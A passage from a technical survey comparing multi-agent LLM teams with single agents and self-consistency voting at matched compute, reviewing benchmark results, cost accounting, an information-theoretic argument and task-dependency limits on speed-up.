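This count weights input and output tokens equally, although providers charge more for output. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so the same five-agent debate costs as much as about 13 answers instead of 20. The meaning of "equal cost" therefore depends on which resource is measured. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent answers and tool calls. Two systems will rarely match on all six, so researchers should say in advance which ones they will match.

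A comparison can support a conclusion even if the team and the baseline don't use exactly the same amount of the chosen resource. It shows that coordination helps only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of that resource. To rule out a gain, the baseline must do at least as well as the team while using no more. Otherwise, the question stays open.

### An audit of nine studies

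Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 team set-ups from nine published studies. The teams scored about four points (0.042) lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines, and did not beat them in 74% of the comparisons. Five of the studies also reported scores for a single answer. In those studies, teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they no longer led when compared with a vote instead.

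The average combines results against different kinds of baseline. The teams trailed baselines with a matched budget by only 1.2 points, but trailed voting baselines, many of which had no matched budget, by 5.1. They also scored 3.2 points below a single answer on average, so the collection includes many teams that performed badly. Six of the nine studies set out to audit multi-agent claims, and the paper states that they are not a random sample of the field. Three of them appear below, so the average isn't independent evidence for their findings.

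The paper also reports its own experiment, which tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among sixteen answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but given these results, debate is unlikely to be more than 3.5 points better than voting.

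Debate also made unanimous agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### The information argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, an April paper, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. The argument goes like this:

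1. A single agent has the full context C, which includes the question and all the reasoning so far. Y is the correct answer.
2. In a team, the agent that gives the final answer works from messages M, and the other agents wrote those messages using only C.
3. Processing a text can't add information about Y that the text didn't contain. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.
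4. Any method of answering from M is also open to an agent that has C, because it could write the messages itself and then apply the method. The lowest possible error rate from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.
5. So if both have the same budget for thinking, and the single agent makes perfect use of its context, the single agent should do at least as well.

If we accept step 2, steps 3 and 4 follow. Step 5 is much less certain because the theorem assumes an ideal reader with unlimited time. A hard maths problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but a model still has to work out the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same prompt, and points out that it doesn't rank debate and voting at equal token use, which only experiments can do.

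Tran and Kiela ran their comparison on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all without tools. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a team had to share among its agents. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two tests.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Team working in sequence | Team with parallel roles | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
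|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 thinking tokens, which leaves hardly any room to reason, most of the teams beat the single agent. At 1,000 the single agent led by three points or more. At 10,000 three of the teams had nearly caught up, but they used many more thinking tokens. The single agent usually stopped well short of the limit. With Qwen3-30B on FRAMES, it used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens at the highest limit, while the debate team used 4,061 and the team that answered independently and then used a judge took 5,571.

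At limits of 1,000 tokens or more, the largest lead for any team over a single agent was with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9% at the 5,000-token limit. Google's service does not strictly enforce the limit, so the two may not have done equal amounts of thinking. With an extra instruction to consider several readings of the question first, a single agent scored 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

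Tran and Kiela also read the reasoning behind the answers. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential team got right. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names per question. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of its 124 losses, the team wrote down the correct answer but then submitted a different one.

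### Where the argument stops applying

The argument depends on a single agent using its context perfectly, which real models don't do. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the model's reasoning text before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better. The single agent stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in a long web search. Because the damage was artificial, the experiment shows that a team can overtake a single agent, but not how often this happens in practice. A team is also only one way to handle an overfull context. Letting Kimi K2.5 delete its history and continue gave it most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp.

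Step 2 fails when the evidence is divided among agents. If twelve subagents each read forty pages that the single agent never opened, their messages contain information that isn't in C. Communication can then add information that voting cannot. But the agents still have to pass the evidence on, and small models do this badly.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five Llama agents four shared facts that favoured the wrong candidate, plus two private facts from the six that favoured the right one. A single model call with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The agents, after debating, chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. All five agents stated all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

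The debate beat a vote of thirty agents with the same partial views, which scored 1% for nearly the same number of tokens. But a sham debate, in which the agents read messages about other questions, scored 24.8%, so the improvement probably did not come from the real messages, which may have done harm by repeating the popular wrong choice. Stronger models do better at this, as Anthropic's similar test with Claude Mythos 5 showed.

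Tools can also add new information to the context, such as test failures and search results. A checker that reliably accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones can keep agents from abandoning right answers during a discussion. But a single agent can run the same tests and searches, so a fair comparison has to give both systems the same tools.

### Six automatic designs against five votes

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, a June paper, tested six of the automatic methods described earlier: ADAS, AFlow, DyLAN, MaAS, MAS-Zero and MAS-Orchestra. The opponent was self-consistency with five answers. They used four base models, GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged most results over three runs. These are the GPT-5 scores:

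| System | GPQA-Diamond | HLE maths | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus | Cost on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 87.1% | 29.9% | 43.9% | 83.3% | $13 |
| Self-consistency, five answers | 87.4% | 33.9% | 57.1% | 83.9% | $67 |
| DyLAN | 82.3% | 35.5% | 56.0% | 76.2% | $46 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8% | 38.2% | 45.5% | 71.6% | $1,370 |
| AFlow | 84.1% | 32.7% | 39.1% | 75.8% | $190 |
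| MaAS | 87.0% | 35.3% | 32.7% | 81.6% | $126 |
| ADAS | 85.2% | 34.6% | 27.2% | 67.6% | $650 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5% | 37.6% | 41.8% | 77.9% | $87 |

With GPT-5, no automatic design beat self-consistency voting except on HLE maths. With the other models there were a few exceptions, such as DyLAN on GPQA-Diamond, but no method led consistently. According to the paper's summary, the automatic designs cost up to ten times as much as self-consistency, but in its results MAS-Zero cost about twenty times as much on BrowseComp-Plus with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

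The costs include the search for a workflow, so AFlow and ADAS would look cheaper if their workflows went on to answer thousands of questions. MAS-Zero would not, because it designs a new team for each question. On BrowseComp-Plus, self-consistency cost five times as much as a single answer and scored only 0.6 points higher.

The baseline had a small advantage because each automatic method came with its own runs of the baselines, and the table shows the best of the baseline scores. This may have added a point or two to the baseline, which is too little to explain most of the gaps.

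The BrowseComp-Plus result is probably weak evidence about web research, because the agents here probably had far less searching to do than in the benchmark's original tests. GPT-5 scored 83.3% here with a single answer per question, at about five cents a question, compared with 70.1% in the original tests with the better search engine. Jwalapuram and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested reasoning over supplied material and did not cover wider tool use.

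### What the extra agents were doing

Jwalapuram and colleagues then found that many of the roles in the generated teams were redundant. DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately on about 70% of questions with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Expert roles such as "molecular chemist" didn't help, since a team of specialists scored 53.4% and a team of identical assistants scored 54.4%.

Seven of AFlow's fourteen final workflows were just a form of voting that ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven scored below the five-answer baseline.

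With GPT-4o, MAS-Zero's final judge picked the first candidate, a plain chain-of-thought answer, more than 45% of the time. It picked one of the five custom designs, which made the method expensive, less than 15% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues call the unused agents "expensive witnesses" and blame a bias towards whichever candidate comes first. That may be right, although picking the first candidate is harmless when several give the same answer.

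The evidence against MAS-Orchestra is weaker. It chose debate for 84.9% of GPQA questions and 79.2% of the harder HLE maths questions, which suggests it wasn't matching effort to difficulty. But the test used its "low" setting, which allows at most one subagent, so the result shows little about the larger teams MAS-Orchestra can build.

### The exception on HLE maths

With GPT-5, five of the six designs beat self-consistency on HLE maths. MAS-Orchestra gained 3.7 points at 27% higher cost, which is a reasonable trade. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5%, compared with 26.2% for self-consistency at almost the same cost. This pattern did not appear with GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120b. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that coordination helps only when the base model is above some level of competence.

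The idea is plausible, but the test had only 168 questions. At these scores, a difference has to be about ten points to be statistically significant, and none of the gains is that large. On this test, MaAS also had an extra operator for writing and running programs, so its gain may come from that operator.

### A team designed by hand

To give teams the best possible chance, Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a task that agents can work on in parallel. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. The answer is the investor who could have made a certain profit earliest, or latest, with one final trade. Agents can work out each investor's figures separately.

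They also designed a team for it by hand. One agent lists the investors, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations. An ordinary Python program starts these agents, passes the results along and picks the winner.

| Base model | Self-consistency | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
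| GPT-4o | 22.1%, $170 | 22.6%, $245 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.1%, $15 | 36.1%, $5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.0%, $478 | 96.5%, $555 |

The best automatic design with GPT-5 reached about 63% and cost $910. So a team can win by a wide margin for little extra money. The automatic methods did not find a good way to divide the work, even when the task had one built in.

This comparison doesn't show that separate agents were necessary. The designers knew how the problems were constructed, and they gave the team a correct plan and a program that made the final comparison without error. The single agent had neither, and it might have done nearly as well with the same plan.

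### One agent playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026) compares agent teams with a single model that plays each role in turn within one conversation. A single model could do this because most teams use the same base model for all their agents, which differ only in their instructions and tools.

The paper proves that the single-agent and team versions would produce the same results under three conditions: tools always return the same output for the same input, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history, and both versions use the same random numbers or none. The proof is short because both versions send the same text to the same model at every step.

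In practice, the single agent has more context than each of the separate agents did, because it keeps the whole conversation. The extra context can help or distract it. Keeping the conversation in one place can also save money, because providers charge less for text they have cached.

Xu and colleagues tried this with workflows from AFlow and from their own search method, OneFlow, which adds a second model that reviews each new design to reduce its cost. The table gives average scores with GPT-4o mini on six code, maths and reading tests, and the total cost of running them.

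| Workflow | Separate agents | One agent playing every role |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9%, $6.28 | 77.7%, $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0%, $2.14 | 79.4%, $1.71 |

One agent roughly matched the team in both cases. The largest drop was on HotpotQA, where the score for AFlow's workflow fell from 72.1% to 68.4%. Most of the savings came from OneFlow's shorter workflows, and merging the agents into one conversation saved less.

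The savings from merging are also estimates, because the researchers assumed ideal reuse of stored text. When they timed the workflows directly on the open model Qwen3-8B, merging made almost no difference. It shortened AFlow's workflow from 55.0 seconds to 53.5 and lengthened OneFlow's from 4.3 to 4.8.

A single agent can't replicate a team that mixes base models. In a small trial, AFlow designed a workflow that used both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored 85.5% on the reading test DROP, better than any workflow with GPT-4o mini alone but below the 87.5% of OneFlow with Haiku alone. A better-designed mixture might score higher, and the Conductor's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from choosing among models.

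### Equal calls in training, unequal calls in use

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026) fixed the number of model calls available for improving each system's prompts. The single agent had one prompt to improve, while the team had three, for a planner, an executor that takes the actions, and a critic that steps in when the executor gets stuck. Every agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B.

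On the 134 test tasks in the text game AlfWorld, the agent scored 65.7% before any improvement. The improved single agent scored 75.4% and the team 76.9%, a difference of two tasks. The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the single agent averaged 0.245 out of 1 and the team 0.185. The difference between the single agent and the team could be due to chance on both benchmarks.

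Only the calls for improving the prompts were equal, although the paper's title refers to equal inference cost. On AlfWorld, the team scored slightly higher but used 1.8 times as many calls at test time, so the result doesn't establish whether coordination helped, only that any benefit was small relative to the extra calls.

Dylan and colleagues found that improving only the critic's prompt raised the score to 75.4%, as much as improving the single agent's prompt did. This casts doubt on their claim that all of the team's improvement came from the executor, which they infer from the search leaving the planner's and critic's prompts empty.

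### Ten benchmarks in one framework

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchAgent, which runs a single agent and six agent teams with the same tools, scoring and step limits. The latest version of the paper, from October, covers ten tests of reasoning, code and tool use. Each system answered 3,302 questions three times with GPT-4.1. The GAIA scores come from one run on the 165 public questions. Jarvis is the system from *HuggingGPT*, and ChatEval is a debate method first built for judging text.

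| System | Ten tests | Tokens, relative to the single agent | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 1.00 | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 1.27 | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 4.34 | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| Debate | 74.69% | 1.39 | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 0.36 | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 0.33 | 39.4% | 25.5% |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 0.49 | 35.8% | 18.8% |

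Across the ten tests, one team beat the single agent and five scored lower. ChatEval and debate scored lower despite using more tokens than the single agent, so coordination didn't help them overall. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so their low scores don't show how they would do with the same number.

EvoAgent beat the single agent overall but used 27% more tokens, so the comparison wasn't at equal cost. About two-thirds of its lead comes from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% against the single agent's 78.3% and used a third fewer tokens. That looks like a real advantage on that test. On competition maths, it did worse than the single agent.

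A team's results can also vary widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. ChatEval scored 22 points above the single agent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about form. On AIME, it solved one or two of thirty problems, while the single agent solved fourteen or fifteen.

The ranking is different on GAIA. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis led by nine points and used fewer tokens than the single agent, though a lead that size on 165 questions could be chance. With Qwen3-32B, the single agent came first, nearly five points ahead of Jarvis. The single agent may also be a weak baseline here, since GPT-4.1 scored about 50% on the same questions in both agents on Princeton's leaderboard, compared with 37.6% in BenchAgent.

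Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, using a workflow that creates agents as the task requires. It answered 66.7% of the GAIA questions and used about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with 332,000 for Jarvis and 460,000 for the single agent. This was by far the best result in the paper. But Claude Code has its own way of running agents and its own limits, so Fu and colleagues treat this as a separate case study and don't credit the gain to the team. They are right to do so, because changing the harness changed scores by up to 80 points in the ARC-AGI-3 results.

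### A study in which teams came out ahead

The best evidence in favor of teams at equal compute comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, May 2026). The paper tested 34 configurations of four methods, using up to about twenty times the compute needed for one answer. One of the methods, mixture-of-agents, works in layers. Several agents answer the question, then each reads all the answers and writes a better one. After one or more such rounds, a final call combines the results.

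The table shows the best result for each method on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten answers, so sampling more answers would not have closed the gap. Mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. Coordination could therefore help even when every agent sees the same question, because once voting has levelled off, the next call may be better used to have a model read and combine the answers.

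Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so neither lead is statistically significant by itself. Wunderlich and colleagues reasonably rely on the pattern across many configurations. Mixture-of-agents also did well on BBH. They still recommend self-consistency for budgets below about three times the cost of one answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite, with mixture-of-agents scoring 7.2 points below voting at equal token use. The model was much smaller, and a weak model may be bad at combining answers. The two papers also used different measures of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted tokens, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time. By their formulas, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about twelve times as long to write a token as to read one, so their measure favors agents that read a lot of each other's work. The five-agent debate that uses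 as many tokens as 20 answers would take only about as much time as 11. A company that runs its own hardware might therefore reasonably choose a team in cases where a customer paying by the token would choose voting.

### Older models and few tools

Most of these comparisons used models that are now well behind the best, and most of the tasks required no tools.

| Study | Base models | Tools |
|---|---|---|
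| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's main experiment | Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| Tran and Kiela | Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemini 2.5 | None |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Few |
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o mini | Few, apart from a travel-planning test |
| Dylan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Actions in a text game and a shop |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B | Web and file tools on GAIA |
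| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | None |

The newest of these models, GPT-5, is more than a year old, and better models could change the result in either direction. A stronger single agent leaves less for a team to improve. But stronger models are also better at sharing what they know and combining other agents' answers, which several of the teams above failed at.

The lack of tools matters more, because these tests mostly leave out divided evidence, where a team has the most to offer. The closest tests with newer models and real searching are the BrowseComp comparisons for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Teams led by about three points in both, after allowing for context management in Kimi's case, but neither developer kept token counts equal.

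## Which kinds of task gain from more agents

Kim and colleagues tried to give single agents and teams equal budgets on tasks that require tools. Their study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using six benchmarks and up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid). On average the teams scored 0.3% lower than the single agents, but the results varied greatly between benchmarks.

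The table gives the single agent's average score and each team's change relative to it.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching a fixed set of documents | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
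| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | – | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Plancraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

These percentages are relative changes, so they can look larger than the differences in score. The 80.8% gain on finance is a rise of 28 points, from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 9.2% gain on web search is a rise of less than three points.

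The budgets averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which is very little for a long search. They also may not have been quite equal. Centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used more tokens, probably under the same limit.

### Web research

Agents can look up separate clues or candidates at the same time, but one of them has to compare each candidate with all the clues. On BrowseComp-Plus, decentralized teams scored 34.7% and single agents 31.8%. Each model was tested on only 50 to 100 questions, so that gap could be due to chance. Anthropic's and Kimi's teams, which had far larger budgets, also gained only about three points on BrowseComp over the strongest single-agent versions.

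Independent teams scored about a third lower than the single agent. No agent could act on another's discovery, and the collector joined the reports without choosing among them. A collector that took a vote might have done better, so this result doesn't show that independent agents always do badly.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams. A strong model helped more as a subagent than as the orchestrator, perhaps because the subagents do the searching and reading. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 42%, compared with 32% for strong models in every role, though the gap could be due to chance.

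### Financial analysis

An analyst's question can often be divided among agents by source. In one merger task, a single agent searched the news, skimmed company filings and then followed leads one at a time. In a centralized team, one agent studied regulation and news, another studied the filings and a third studied the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

A single agent has to do the final calculation. If one agent reports revenue for the calendar year and another reports costs for a financial year ending in June, subtracting one from the other gives the wrong profit. An orchestrator can catch the mismatch only if the reports include the dates their figures cover.

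All four kinds of team did much better than a single agent on Finance Agent. Teams whose agents communicated also cut factual errors by 31.4%, more than on any other benchmark, which Kim and colleagues attribute to structured numbers being easy to verify. The exact gain in score is less certain. They report an overall average of 63.1% for centralized teams, but the scores for each company's models are all higher (63.6%, 74.0% and 79.0%), so these figures can't all be averages over the same runs. Still, an error in one figure would not explain large gains in all four designs.

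### Software

Agents can build the database, server and interface of a web application separately, but they have to agree on how the parts connect. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone. Its example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent decided how high the bird jumps and another placed the pipes, each part could work on its own and the game could still be unplayable.

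Repairing a single bug usually leaves less work to divide among agents. Kim and colleagues found that every kind of team scored below the single agent on SWE-bench Verified. They used only 20 tasks per model on this benchmark and on Terminal-Bench, so the results are good evidence against a large gain from teams but don't establish much else.

Building a whole application suits a team better. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) reported an experiment in which GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as a team in which a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Other agents then tested the finished applications by clicking through them, and the score is the share of tests passed.

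| Model and reasoning effort | Score, alone → team | Cost per app, alone → team | Median minutes, alone → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 |

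Using a team cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, depending on the model and effort. Of the four differences in score, only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort is statistically significant, and it remains so after allowing for the four comparisons Vals AI made.

Sol gained more from extra reasoning than from a team. Alone at max effort, it scored four points higher than its medium-effort team, though it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. Switching models was better value still, since Opus alone at medium effort scored slightly higher than Sol's max-effort team for less than half the price.

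Sol's lead agent split the work within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually wrote a shared contract for how the parts would fit together, then started builder and tester agents in successive waves. A contract should prevent mismatched parts, but each wave has to wait for the one before, and Opus's teams were slower than its single agents.

Most of the extra cost came from resending context. At max effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent. Vals AI ran each of the eight setups only once, on one kind of software, so other projects could give different results.

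*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a much larger project at Cursor, a company that sells coding agents. Swarms of agents rebuilt the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust, using only SQLite's documentation. Planner agents keep splitting the goal into smaller pieces, and worker agents write the code. The two roles never overlap, so no agent has to hold both the overall design and the details in its context. Lin suspects that this separation helps more than the parallel work does.

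Cursor's new swarm, using Grok 4.5, passed 80% of a hidden set of database tests in four hours. The old swarm, with the same model and time limit, went so far off course that Cursor paused it before its second hour. One danger in swarms of this size is "split-brain design", in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same feature in different ways. Cursor wrote its own version control system, partly to detect such conflicts. It can handle about 1,000 saved changes per second, while the company's earlier browser-building swarm peaked at about 1,000 per hour.

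The experiment is evidence that a swarm needs good coordination, but it compared one swarm with another, so it doesn't show that a swarm beats a single agent. Cursor also has a commercial interest in swarms working well. SQLite is a favourable test case, because its behaviour is well documented and models have probably seen its public source code in training.

Cursor also got similar quality, at very different costs, whether a strong model did everything or only planned for cheaper workers. This differs from Kim and colleagues' result on web search, where strong subagents mattered more. A worker with a narrow piece of code and a clear specification may need less judgment than a subagent choosing among web pages.

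### Mathematics

A long proof consists of lemmas, which are smaller results that agents can prove separately. If the agents write their proofs in Lean, a program can check each one, which is a large part of why Martin's thousand agents could divide up the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The overall plan can't be divided in the same way, because a lemma is useful only if it is true and the rest of the proof needs it.

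*Maestro* (Zhou, 2026) can revise its plan when a lemma fails. Each prover that gets stuck reports why, and a coordinator with access to the whole proof can give it a hint, correct a false lemma, or withdraw a flawed branch and plan it again. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, while Claude Code with the same model proved 19. The gap is too large to be chance, but the two systems may have used different amounts of computation.

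A reliable checker also makes a simple agent quite strong. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an elaborate agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

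In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (December 2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues proposed Agent Management Science, a field that applies research on human organizations to agents. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organization that worked in phases solved 78%.

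The phases are meant to keep agents out of "idea basins". Agents that collaborate from the start tend to settle early on one line of reasoning and stay with it, much like groupthink among people. The phased system therefore explores alternatives first, which keeps more approaches under consideration, and then has a team check each promising answer for errors.

The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solved problems. With so few problems, only the difference between 8 and 18 is statistically significant. The headline chart omits token counts, so it doesn't show whether the three systems used equal computation. Exploring several approaches and assigning a team to each promising answer would normally take more model calls than running one team of four, and some of the gain may come from the extra calls.

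In a separate test called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as several teams. The better arrangement gained up to 13 points, but which one was better depended on the task.

### Planning with strict order

Plancraft's tasks are to make objects in Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. Each move also changes what is possible next, so one agent should both plan the moves and track the inventory.

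On Plancraft, all the teams did far worse than the single agent. Hybrid teams lost the least, at 39.1%, and independent teams lost 70.0%. The important difference from Finance Agent is that Plancraft's steps depend on each other, while much of the financial research can run in parallel. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the losses, because the study gives the two benchmarks nearly the same complexity score, 0.42 for Plancraft and 0.41 for Finance Agent.

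Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a task as a graph in which a step can start only after all its prerequisites have finished. A made-up graph for a merger report shows how this limits a team:

| Step | Minutes | Prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| A. Plan the report | 2 | None |
| B. Read the filings | 10 | A |
| C. Read the news | 6 | A |
| D. Study competitors | 8 | A |
| E. Reconcile the figures | 4 | B and C |
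| F. Write the conclusion | 6 | D and E |

One agent needs 36 minutes to produce the report. With two agents, one reads the filings and reconciles the figures while the other reads the news and then studies the competitors. Both finish these steps at minute 16, and the report is ready at minute 22. More agents would save no time, because steps A, B, E and F have to be done in order and take 22 minutes by themselves.

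If W is the total work and L is the length of the longest chain, the speed-up from n agents is

speed-up ≤ the smaller of n and W / L

Here W / L is 36 / 22, or about 1.6. If exchanging reports adds three minutes before E and three before F, the team takes 28 minutes and is only 1.3 times as fast as one agent. In Plancraft, almost the whole task is one chain, so a team has to communicate but saves hardly any time.

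The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the classic version of this argument in 1967, about computers with several processors. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) cites it in modelling organizations of people and agents. If a tenth of the work can't be divided, ten agents are at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand are at most 9.9 times.

Chai modelled his simulated tasks on two real searches for better ways to train AI models. A typical simulated task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and deeper steps take longer. With these settings, even an unlimited number of agents could finish a task only about 30 times as fast as one agent. In one of the real searches, the best result was 94% of the way down the graph of steps. Extra agents can cover the shallow steps quickly, but they still have to work through a long chain of steps to reach a result that deep.

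### Predicting whether a team will help

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all 260 results to predict which design would do best. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 · P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above this threshold, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers the score, because coordination costs more than the small remaining room for improvement is worth.

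The 45% threshold is not very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and values within that range would move the threshold a long way in either direction. When Kim and colleagues accounted for results from the same benchmark being related, the term that produces the threshold was no longer clearly significant. The finding that held up best was the much less surprising one that teams tend to do well on tasks that a single agent also does well on.

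The threshold also has exceptions. Single agents scored 62.9% on WorkBench, yet decentralized teams still did better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored only 34.4%, yet centralized teams did worse. In Vals AI's test, Sol scored 77.6% alone and its team scored 7.3 points higher, at 2.5 times the cost. But on the two software tests, the threshold correctly predicted the result for about 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It is safer to treat it as a rough tendency for teams to add less when a single agent already does well.

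The study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks overall, and independent teams failed 63.0%, or 1.2 times as many. Central checking probably does help, since an orchestrator can reject a subagent's mistake before it reaches the final answer, but by far less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

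The formula's cross-validated R², measured on held-out results, was only 0.373. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination improved the predictions very little.

The formula was better at choosing among designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-back combinations. Random guessing would get 20% right, and a formula based only on the model's ability got 54%. But these combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula predicted scores poorly on a benchmark it had no data from. A developer whose task resembles those benchmarks could use the formula's choice as a first guess. For a new kind of task, testing a single agent and a team on some examples would be better.

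### When to merge subagents into one agent

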